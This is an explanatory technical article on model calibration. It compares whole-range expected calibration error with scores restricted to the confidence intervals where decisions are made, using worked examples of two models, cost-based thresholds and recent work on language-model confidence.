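# Measuring the calibration of model confidence only in the intervals used for decisions

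## Confidence, calibration error and decision thresholds

Many machine-learning models give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches actual results. For example, a weather model that predicts a 70% chance of rain on many days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70% of them. Researchers usually summarize a model's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole confidence scale.

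People who act on a model's confidence often use only a small part of the confidence scale. Suppose a hospital lets software clear a scan without a radiologist when its confidence is 0.95 or higher. A radiologist reads the scans with a confidence of 0.6 anyway, so whether the software is right about 60% or 50% of them doesn't change how they are handled. Some researchers therefore propose measuring calibration only in an interval of interest, the part of the scale on which decisions depend. Others would keep every possible cut-off in the score, limit the cut-offs rather than the predictions, or give serious errors more weight. All these approaches start from the same few definitions and a short calculation that sets a cut-off based on how serious each kind of error is.

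### Where the confidence number comes from

For an ordinary classifier, confidence is a class probability. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a model that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and toads. For one picture it outputs 0.78 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.10 for toad, so the answer is "cat" and the confidence is 0.78. The other two probabilities are not used. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes this "top-label" approach as the most common one. With this approach, confidence cannot be less than one third when there are three classes, or less than one half when there are two.

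In yes/no forecasts, the number is usually the probability that the event happens. It can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, and a forecast of 0.1 counts as 0.1 rather than as 0.9 confidence in "no".

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token, so multiplying the probabilities along an answer gives a probability for the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, and researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens. Multiple-choice questions are simpler, since the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Users of commercial models often cannot see these probabilities, but they can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense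 (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also count hedging and refusal, which readers take as signs of doubt even without a number. They warn against treating these signals as interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured two of these signals on the same 1,000 factual questions in four models. One was the token probability of the answer, which they first rescaled with a single parameter to bring it closer to observed accuracy. For the other, they showed each model its own answer in a separate query and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. The phrases were worse at separating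 right answers from wrong ones, but they helped to predict when the models would decline to answer, beyond what the token probabilities predicted. A calibration figure therefore applies to a particular signal as well as a particular model. The signal's resolution also matters. For example, the phrases can't be used to apply a cut-off of 0.95, because it falls in the middle of the top class.

Models also differ in which parts of the confidence scale they use. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models 200 four-option questions and had them give a probability from 0% to 100% with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6's confidences spread over the full range. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were nearly all close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so a calibration score limited to the range from 40% to 70% would have almost no data for that model.

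### Calibration and its usual score

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } [0,1].$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined for groups of predictions and is of little use for judging a single one. As Lane points out, a single prediction at 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, and these errors can cancel out only over a set of predictions.

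Calibration is also different from accuracy. Pavlovic shows that a model with an ECE of 0 need not be highly accurate. In the example, a model answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats, so it gets the other three wrong.

Calibration at every $p$ is a strong requirement, and checking it only above a cut-off is a recognised way to weaken it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses a weather forecaster to illustrate three versions of the requirement. The first asks only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. The second asks for the same match on the days when the forecast was above some threshold $t$. The third, the full definition given by the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1982, requires that, for every $t$, it rain on a fraction $t$ of the days with forecast $t$.

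Confidences rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort predictions into bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues note, the plain diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may concern half of the data or a handful of cases.

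ECE puts the counts back in and reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of predictions whose confidence falls in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is its size, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. The term $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so overconfidence and underconfidence count equally.

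The rest of the debate concerns the factor $|B_m|/n$, which weights each bin by the share of predictions that fall in it, regardless of how those predictions are used. If two bins are equally full, a gap of 0.1 at confidence 0.55 adds as much to ECE as a gap of 0.1 at 0.95. Because modern classifiers tend to be very confident, one or two bins often account for most of the total, according to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019). The paper also lists faults of ECE as an estimate, such as its dependence on the choice of bins.

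The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any single bin, while ECE is the weighted average of the gaps in all bins. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of $(p_i-y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. It reflects both calibration and how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier that always answers "cat" at 0.7 has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.21.

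Evaluators who publish calibration figures commonly publish one per model. Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists a calibration error next to the accuracy of most models. This is a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging them. Among the five highest-ranked models with a figure, it ranges from 20 to 51 percentage points. These errors are large, but they don't show whether a model is poorly calibrated at a confidence of 0.5 or at 0.95. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results at all in the public reports for nine recent model families.

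### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Suppose a user can do one of two things with an answer: accept it, or reject it and pass the question to a human reviewer. Accepting a wrong answer costs $c$. Rejecting a right one costs $1-c$, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $c(1-p)$ on average and rejecting it costs $(1-c)p$. Accepting is at least as good when

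$$c(1-p)\le(1-c)p, \quad\text{that is, when } p\ge c.$$

A user's decision threshold is the confidence at which the best action changes, and it equals $c$, the loss from a wrong acceptance. When $c=0.9$, a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, and the user should accept only answers with at least a 0.9 probability of being right.

Letting the two costs add up to 1 is only a convenience. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision. When correct decisions have zero cost, the threshold is the cost of a wrong acceptance divided by the sum of the two error costs, so costs of $90 and $10 give the same threshold, 0.9, as costs of 0.9 and 0.1.

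The calculation uses the true probability $p$, but the user sees only the model's confidence. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state as a theorem that, for a calibrated model, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is $c$. If the model is not calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 on its confidence may correspond to a true probability of 0.8 or 0.97, which can raise the expected cost of the user's decisions. The user could shift the threshold to compensate, but Flores and colleagues observe that finding the best threshold for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

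Even a single user may have several thresholds. In an example of Elkan's, a bank decides whether to approve a credit-card transaction of $x$ dollars. It earns 2% of $x$ by approving a legitimate transaction and loses all of $x$ by approving a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. To maximize its expected return, the bank should approve when the probability that the transaction is legitimate is at least $(x+20)/(1.02x+40)$. This threshold is about 0.85 for a transaction of $100 and 0.96 for one of $1,000. If most of the bank's transactions are between these amounts, most of its thresholds are between about 0.85 and 0.96.

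A language model's instructions can include the same arithmetic, so that the model applies the threshold itself. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ with each question: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9, the same nine-to-one ratio as before, and answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.9. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models they tested use internal confidence signals when told to abstain below a given level. Training models to follow such targets has been harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method, *Explicit Risk Thresholding*, did not produce distinct behaviour at different targets, and presents a replacement. Calibration scores concern the more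 usual arrangement, in which the model reports a number and someone else applies the cut-off.

### Two models with errors in different places

In an invented example of the disagreement, models A and B each make 1,000 predictions, 200 at each of five confidence levels. The gap is the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Confidence | Predictions per model | Accuracy of A | Gap of A | Accuracy of B | Gap of B |
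|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0 |

Each level holds a fifth of the predictions, so each gap enters ECE with weight 0.2. The ECE is $0.2\times0.15=0.03$ for A and $0.2\times(0.10+0.10+0.10)=0.06$ for B. A is therefore twice as well calibrated as B by whole-range ECE.

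B does better on the other two scores. The maximum calibration error is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, and the Brier score is 0.1945 for A and 0.1855 for B. B has the better Brier score even though A gets more answers right overall (720 against 690), because B's confidences separate its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

A user with $c=0.9$ accepts the 200 answers at 0.95 and sends the other 800 to review. With model A, the user expects about 10 errors among the accepted answers but gets 40, for a total loss of 36 at 0.9 per error. Sending all 200 to review would have meant rejecting 160 right answers at 0.1 each, for a loss of 16, so trusting A's confidence more than doubled the loss. With model B, the accepted answers contain the expected 10 errors, for a loss of 9, compared with 19 if all 200 had gone to review. B is overconfident at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, but this doesn't affect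 the user, because those answers already go to review and their lower true accuracy means review is still the right choice.

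## The case for scoring selected confidence intervals

Model A has the better whole-range ECE in this example, but a user with a threshold of 0.9 loses four times as much with A as with B. Some researchers think calibration scores should reflect such differences, so they would measure calibration only at the confidence values people act on.

Kirchenbauer, Oaks and Heim (2022), in *What Is Your Metric Telling You?*, argue that a calibration measure should fit the context in which a classifier is used. A clinician may order more laboratory tests when a classifier strongly predicts an unexpected condition. A self-driving car may turn to a higher-resolution sensor when its vision system is unsure whether an object is a pedestrian. Standard ECE covers only the confidence in the top answer, averaged over all inputs, and may fit neither use. The paper recommends context-specific measures when the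 evaluator knows in advance how people will use the classifier. A developer who publishes one figure for many unknown users doesn't know which confidence levels they act on.

Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023), in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, reach a similar view with medicine in mind. They argue that ECE can hide a serious error in one part of the scale. They say such an error does harm when a displayed confidence sways a person's judgement, or when software decides automatically and the model is badly calibrated near the cut-off. Unlike the strictest supporters of restricted scoring, they keep a score for the whole scale alongside the local ones. *FALCON-Discover* (2026), which looks for concentrations of confident mistakes in tabular data, also keeps ECE as a reference. It argues that ECE and similar averages don't show whether a reviewer could find most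 of the dangerous high-confidence errors by checking a small share of the cases.

### Building a score for one use

Kirchenbauer and colleagues build calibration scores from separate parts, using a general framework that Vaicenavicius and colleagues published in 2019. Each part can be changed to suit a particular use.

The first part transforms the model's output and the true label. For ordinary ECE, it keeps only the largest probability and replaces the label with 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if wrong. Another transformation adds the probabilities of classes that lead to the same action. If the user of the animal classifier treats cats and dogs alike, the probabilities of 0.78 for cat and 0.12 for dog become 0.90 for "cat or dog", and confusing the two no longer counts as an error. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that applies the same penalty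 to several kinds of violation.

The evaluator then sorts the transformed outputs into bins and calculates two averages for each bin $m$: the average output $\bar g_m$ and the average label $\bar y_m$. A distance function $d$ turns these two averages into an error, and the score is the weighted sum

$$\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,d(\bar g_m,\bar y_m),$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions in all the bins together. The usual ECE results from the top-answer transformation, 15 bins of equal width and a distance equal to the plain gap between confidence and accuracy.

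Restricted scoring also needs a selection operator, $\lambda$, which takes the test set and returns a subset of it. For example, $\lambda_{g(x)>0.95}$ keeps only the cases in which the model's output $g(x)$ is above 0.95. Kirchenbauer and colleagues imagine a classifier that estimates whether a patient has a disease, and a system that alerts a physician only when the classifier's output is above 0.95. The hospital can then calculate the calibration error on those cases alone.

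Evaluators should select the predictions that the user would accept before binning them. With fifteen equal-width bins, for example, a cut-off of 0.9 falls inside the bin that runs from about 0.867 to 0.933. An evaluator who kept only the top bins of an existing reliability diagram would therefore either include some predictions that the user doesn't accept or drop some that the user accepts.

### Two ways to divide

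Let $I$ be the interval of interest and $n_I$ the number of predictions whose confidence falls in it. If the bins $B_m$ cover exactly this interval, the normalised restricted calibration error is

$$\mathrm{RCE}_{\mathrm{norm}}(I)=\sum_{B_m\subseteq I}\frac{|B_m|}{n_I}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The unnormalised form divides by the number of all predictions, $n$, instead:

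$$\mathrm{RCE}_{\mathrm{unnorm}}(I)=\sum_{B_m\subseteq I}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|=\frac{n_I}{n}\,\mathrm{RCE}_{\mathrm{norm}}(I).$$

The score of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is of the normalised kind, since their operator removes the other cases before anyone counts $N$.

Each model in the example makes 200 of its 1,000 predictions with confidence of 0.9 or higher. In that range, Model A has a calibration gap of 0.15 and Model B has none.

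| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-range ECE | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Confidence of at least 0.9, normalised | 0.15 | 0 |
| Confidence of at least 0.9, unnormalised | 0.03 | 0 |
| Confidence below 0.9, normalised | 0 | 0.075 |
| Confidence below 0.9, unnormalised | 0 | 0.06 |

The normalised form gives the average gap among the answers in the interval. It suits someone who has just accepted an answer and wants to know how far to trust the stated confidence. For model A the gap is 15 percentage points, which here means 15 more wrong answers than expected in every 100 accepted. The unnormalised form gives the interval's contribution to the error over all questions. It suits someone planning for the whole workload, who can expect 30 extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions with A. (The scores translate into extra errors this directly only because A is overconfident throughout the interval.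 Underconfidence would raise the scores too, without adding errors.)

The two forms can differ greatly when the interval holds few predictions. Suppose a third model gives a confidence of 0.95 on only 20 of 1,000 predictions and is right on 16 of them. Its normalised score is 0.15, the same as A's, but its unnormalised score is only 0.003.

An advantage of unnormalised scores is that they can be added across non-overlapping intervals. In the table, each model's two unnormalised scores sum to its ECE, so they show how much of the ECE comes from each side of the cut-off. This property is also useful in proofs. One proof in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) splits an interval into pieces and bounds the error on each separately. The error is the average of outcome minus forecast, with cases outside the interval counted as zero. This average is signed, so overconfidence and underconfidence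 can cancel out within a piece, but they can't cancel out between the bins of a restricted calibration error.

The choice of denominator also affects accuracy. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports a model's accuracy both on the attempts where it did not abstain and on all attempts, with abstentions counted as failures. The paper notes that these two figures differ only in the normalising factor. For a cautious model, dividing by all attempts lowers both accuracy and calibration error, so its accuracy looks worse but its calibration looks better.

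Famiglini and colleagues avoid the choice by scoring one bin at a time. Their local index is 1 for perfect calibration and 0 for the largest gap possible at that confidence. If $e$ is the average confidence in a bin and $o$ the observed frequency, their geometric definition simplifies to

$$1-\frac{|o-e|}{\max(e,\,1-e)}.$$

Dividing by the largest possible gap puts all the bins on a common scale from 0 to 1, but it also means that a given gap lowers the index less at high confidence. Model A's gap of 0.15 at confidence 0.95 gives an index of 0.84, while Model B's smaller gap of 0.10 at 0.55 gives a worse index of 0.82. A user who accepts only answers above 0.9 would therefore need to read the index for the top bin without comparing it with the index for other bins.

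### Choosing the interval

All of these scores need an interval, which the evaluator can choose in several ways. If the evaluator knows how harmful errors are, that determines the threshold, such as 0.9 for the user in the example. The obvious interval then runs from the threshold to 1, because it contains all the answers that the user accepts.

However, this interval leaves out harmful underconfidence below the cut-off. Suppose a model gives 200 answers a confidence of 0.85, and 190 of them are right. The user sends them all to review, for a loss of 19, at 0.1 for each right answer rejected. Accepting them all would have produced a loss of only 9, from the ten wrong answers. The model's underconfidence therefore adds 10 to the user's loss, but a score restricted to confidences of at least 0.9 excludes these answers. Extending the interval down to 0.8 would include them. This is a reason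 to examine confidences near the cut-off on both sides, as Famiglini and colleagues do. How far below the cut-off the interval should extend depends on how underconfident the model might be, which the evaluator may not know in advance.

A user with several thresholds needs a wider interval. Elkan's bank has thresholds from about 0.85 to 0.96 for transactions between $100 and $1,000. That interval contains the forecasts for which the bank's decision depends on the amount. But the bank also approves every transaction of these amounts with a forecast of 0.99, and if only 90% of those were legitimate, it would be approving many that it should refuse. Forecasts outside the range of the thresholds can therefore also lead to bad decisions.

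A published guideline could also supply the cut-off. If a medical society recommended a treatment for patients above a stated risk, every clinic that followed the recommendation would use the same cut-off, and evaluators could compare models there without asking each clinic about its costs. They would still have to decide how wide an interval around the cut-off to score.

In other cases, an automation rule fixes the interval. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) considers a system that processes a language model's confident grades automatically and sends the rest to human graders. The interval starts at the rule's cut-off, whether or not the designers derived that cut-off from costs. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) uses a default threshold of 0.8, on the grounds that developers are most likely to deploy code above that level without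 further review. This reason wouldn't apply to a team that reviews all of its code.

Some rules fix the number of cases rather than a confidence threshold. A clinic might have enough reviewers for 800 of its 1,000 scans and let software clear the 200 with the highest confidence. ECE@k, which Lane describes in a review of calibration metrics, suits these rules because it uses only the $k$ most confident predictions. With $k=200$, model A scores 0.15. With $k=400$, the score also includes the well-calibrated answers at 0.85 and falls to 0.075. ECE@k compares models on equal numbers of predictions, but the lowest confidence included can differ between models. Lane also describes a version that averages the score over several values of $k$, so that it depends less on any one choice.

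### Errors that stay within a category

An interval can also come from the categories that users see. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point to research showing that people reason poorly about exact probabilities, especially small ones. Designers may therefore show "high confidence" instead of 0.93. A person who sees only the category can't be misled by a gap between 0.93 and 0.91, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose a distance that ignores such gaps. For a category that runs from $l$ to $h$, it is

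$$d_{[l,h]}(\bar g,\bar y)=\max\bigl(0,\;l-\bar y,\;\bar y-h\bigr).$$

The error is zero if the observed frequency $\bar y$ is inside the category, and otherwise it is the distance from $\bar y$ to the category's nearest limit. The model's average output $\bar g$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side and matters only for the selection operator, which first picks out the predictions that belong to the category.

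If "high confidence" means 0.9 to 1, model A's category-tolerant error is 0.10, because its answers at 0.95 confidence have an accuracy of 0.80, which is 0.10 below the lower limit. The plain gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Model B's category-tolerant error is 0.

This distance suits a user with a single cut-off rather well. Suppose a group of answers has an average confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.91. The plain gap is 0.08, but the category-tolerant error is 0 because accepting the answers is still the right decision at a threshold of 0.9. The gap would matter to someone who also used the confidence to plan how many mistakes to correct, since they would expect one mistake per hundred answers and find nine.

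The category-tolerant distance depends heavily on where the categories begin and end. In a case study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether images in tweets about humanitarian crises were informative, and divided its confidence into low (0 to 0.33), medium (0.33 to 0.66) and high (0.66 to 1). With these categories, model A has no error, because an accuracy of 0.80 still counts as high. Model B has a tiny error, because its answers at 0.75 have an accuracy of 0.65, just below the 0.66 boundary. A therefore scores slightly better than B, although the user with a threshold of 0.9 loses far more with A. The distance is useful for decisions only if the category boundaries are close to the points where people change what they do.

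### Selecting by confidence or by true label

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also allow the selection operator to use the true label. An evaluator of a self-driving car's vision system might keep only the images that show a pedestrian, because mistakes there are the most dangerous. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compare selecting by true label to the true positive rate, the share of real pedestrians that a system detects. Selecting by confidence is more like the positive predictive value, the share of detections that are real pedestrians.

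Selecting cases by their outcome can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, while selecting them by forecast does not. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 70 of them, an evaluator who selects the days by their forecast finds a calibration gap of 0. An evaluator who selects only the 70 rainy days finds a gap of 0.3, because the average forecast is still 70% but it rained on 100% of those days. To score 0 on the rainy days, the forecaster would have to forecast rain with certainty on every one of them.

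A score restricted by label thus measures how far confidence falls short in cases of a certain kind, which can be useful. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues selected images of one butterfly family, for instance, the score reflected how much probability the models gave to the correct family. But it doesn't measure calibration, which is defined over all cases with a given confidence. Users also can't apply the same selection in practice, because they don't know the true label when deciding what to do. Selecting by confidence avoids both problems. A model that is calibrated at every confidence is also calibrated within any interval.

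A third option is to select bins by the direction of the error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the Positive Calibration Error, which it credits to Ma and colleagues. This score includes only the bins where average confidence exceeds accuracy, wherever they are on the scale. It would suit a user who worries about overconfidence but not underconfidence. It wouldn't help the user in the example choose between A and B, because every gap in both models is due to overconfidence. If the bins keep their usual weights, the scores equal the whole-range ECE, 0.03 for A and 0.06 for B.

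### Earlier scores that leave out predictions

Calibration researchers were already leaving out some predictions before they began to argue about decision thresholds. In their 2019 study of calibration measures, Nixon and colleagues included thresholded adaptive calibration error, which ignores probabilities below a limit such as 0.01 or 0.001 and puts the same number of predictions in each bin. They wanted to score the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, but a classifier with 1,000 classes gives almost all of them a probability close to zero. Without the limit, these tiny values would fill most of the bins. Like restricted calibration error, the score leaves out some predictions, but the limit isn't meant to match a decision threshold, since nobody makes decisions at 0.01 in this setting. Lane reports that Nixon and colleagues recommend the measure only when there are more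 than 100 classes.

Selective classification is closer in purpose. A system may decline to predict, and evaluators score the predictions it accepts. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, use a selective calibration error that they credit to Fisch and colleagues (2022). This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among accepted predictions, so it corresponds to the normalised form.

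However, the accepted predictions need not form an interval. In the method of Zollo and colleagues, a separate selection model decides which predictions to accept. It typically uses the classifier's internal representation of the input rather than the classifier's confidence, so it can accept one prediction at 0.7 and reject another with the same confidence. The selection model also learns to accept predictions that make the calibration error small, whereas the user's decisions determine an interval of interest before the evaluator measures the error within it.

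Zollo and colleagues warn that selecting for calibration can reduce accuracy. Suppose two groups of predictions both have a confidence of 0.7, but the first is right 99% of the time and the second 70%. To improve calibration, the system should reject the first group and keep the second. This is a strange choice if the goal is correct answers, but Zollo and colleagues argue that it is acceptable in many applications where people rely on the probabilities themselves.

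### Language models above a cut-off

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate ECE on only some of a language model's answers. They use different names for this calculation and different rules for selecting the answers, and most don't present it as a new way to measure calibration.

The most explicit definition is the "coverage-conditional ECE" in *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026). The paper tests four small models, with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters, on 204 logic problems. Each model gives the probability that a conclusion follows from some premises and, in a separate query, the probability that the opposite follows. In the default setting, a model commits to an answer if at least one of these probabilities is 0.60 or more. Otherwise its answer counts as "uncertain". The coverage-conditional ECE uses only the committed answers and normalises by their number. The paper adds it to detect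 poor calibration among those answers.

Such a figure can be misleading, as the best score the paper discusses shows. Qwen2.5-3B has a coverage-conditional ECE of 0.089, against 0.187 for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the larger model committed to an answer on only 15 of the 204 problems, and the smaller one on about 63. In an appendix, the paper calls the larger model's score "an artifact of aggressive filtering" and not evidence of good calibration. Elsewhere it describes the same difference as the only genuine improvement from the larger model. The first reading is safer because 15 answers are too few to show much.

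The paper also states that a model can halve its apparent ECE by halving its coverage, without becoming better calibrated on the answers it gives. The proof assumes that uncertain answers add nothing to the error. This is true of an unnormalised restricted score but not of ordinary ECE, which also counts the gap between confidence and accuracy for low-confidence answers. In the unnormalised form, the two models' scores would be about 0.007 and 0.058. The larger model's advantage would grow from a factor of about two to nearly nine, purely because it gives so few confident answers.

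*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) raises the confidence threshold for answering in steps from 0 to 1 and calculates the ECE of the accepted answers at each step, along with their error rate and the share of questions answered. A reader can then look up the figures for a particular threshold. The paper warns against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 accepted answers. The same caution seems reasonable for the ECE, which divides those answers further into bins, and Qwen2.5-3B's 15 answers are well below 50.

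*Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of how well reasoning models' confidence reflects whether they are right, calculates calibration scores on factual benchmarks using only the questions that a model attempted. This makes sense if people see only the attempted answers, but the selection doesn't correspond to any interval of confidence, since a model may attempt a question and give a low confidence.

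Other papers examine calibration at high confidence without defining a restricted score. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and sorted 200 predictions per model into five levels of confidence. It reports the calibration error at each level alongside the overall ECE. For almost all the models, the largest errors were at the two highest levels. The paper argues that confidence is of little value as a guardrail if high confidence can't be trusted, and that accepting only answers above the fourth level would be unsafe for most of the models. GPT-5.2 was the main exception, with an error of 0.008 at the top level, and Claude 4.5 Opus had an error of 0.05 there. These single-level errors are effectively normalised restricted errors.

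*MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from many languages and cultures, reports that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%. This implies that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by at least 40 percentage points in the interval that a cautious user would rely on most. The paper measures calibration because users could discount unreliable answers if models could signal their uncertainty on culturally unfamiliar questions. However, its main calibration score is the whole-range ECE, which was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2-high and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next.

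Researchers don't always restrict the calibration score to the interval used for decisions, even when the automation rule is clear. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* uses the standard ECE over all grades, although the obvious interval to score is the one where confidence is high enough to skip human review.

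## The case for covering every threshold

A calibration score restricted to confidences of 0.9 or higher suits users whose thresholds lie in that range. Most models also have other users, and some people rely on a model's confidence without ever applying a threshold. Opponents of restricted scores therefore argue that a score should cover the whole scale, so that it is informative for everyone. They include theorists who have worked out what a small calibration error guarantees to people who act on a model's confidence. That work has produced a score that uses intervals without choosing any of them in advance.

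### One model, many users

In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of a rain forecast used by three people. One is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, another whether to hold a party indoors, and a third whether to turn off the sprinklers. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. The umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. A calibration score limited to forecasts above 0.9 doesn't measure the accuracy of forecasts near 0.1, where this person's decision changes. If the forecasts are calibrated over the whole scale, all three people can apply their own thresholds as though the forecast were the true probability.

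Models A and B from the earlier example also look different to different users. A user's regret is the extra cost of acting on the model's confidence instead of following a stated better rule. In the table below, that rule is the best one available to someone who knows the true accuracy at each confidence level. The figures are per 1,000 answers, and the costs of the two errors add up to 1 as before.

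| User's threshold | Regret with A | Regret with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0 |

With B, for instance, the user with a threshold of 0.6 accepts the 200 answers at confidence 0.65, of which only 110 are right. The 90 wrong ones cost 54, whereas rejecting all 200 would have cost 44. Three of the five users can trust A's confidence but not B's, and a score restricted to the top of the scale would hide this from them. (Regret is not the whole cost of using a model. The user at 0.6 pays 158 in total with A and 156 with B, because B separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.)

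Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) note in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* that a model may serve one user with several objectives, so even a developer with a single customer may face several thresholds. Thresholds also change after release. A hospital might raise its cut-off after a serious mistake, or lower it from 0.95 to 0.8 when radiologists are scarce. If the evaluators scored only confidences above 0.95, the hospital would have no evidence about the model's calibration on the scans between 0.8 and 0.95 that it would now clear.

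Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, study omnipredictors, which are designed for this situation. An omnipredictor is a single model that does nearly as well, for every loss function in a large class, as the best model from some comparison set does for that loss function. Users can choose their loss function after training without retraining the model. The method relies partly on calibration at every threshold. To measure this, an evaluator picks a threshold, averages outcome minus forecast over all cases with the sign reversed on one side of the threshold, and repeats this for every possible threshold. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest result in absolute value. Okoroafor and colleagues prove that, for every loss function with values between −1 and 1, the average loss a user expects from the forecasts differs from the average loss they incur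 by at most $2\varepsilon$. They also prove that for some loss function the difference is at least about $\varepsilon$. An evaluator who skipped some thresholds could not guarantee the upper bound to users whose losses depend on them.

### Uses without a threshold

Some people need the probability itself. A manager who wants to know how many of 1,000 answers will be right can add up the confidences, which come to 750 for both A and B. The actual numbers are 720 for A and 690 for B, so the forecasts are too high by 30 and 60. The sum includes every answer, even those a cautious user would send to review.

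Forecasts also serve as inputs to other forecasts. If a project needs two independent steps to succeed, with forecast probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, its forecast chance of success is 0.3. If the first probability should have been 0.5, the correct result is 0.25. An error in either input changes the result, even though neither is near the top of the scale. The same is true when someone averages several models' forecasts for one event. These calculations have no cut-off, so there is no obvious part of the scale to leave out.

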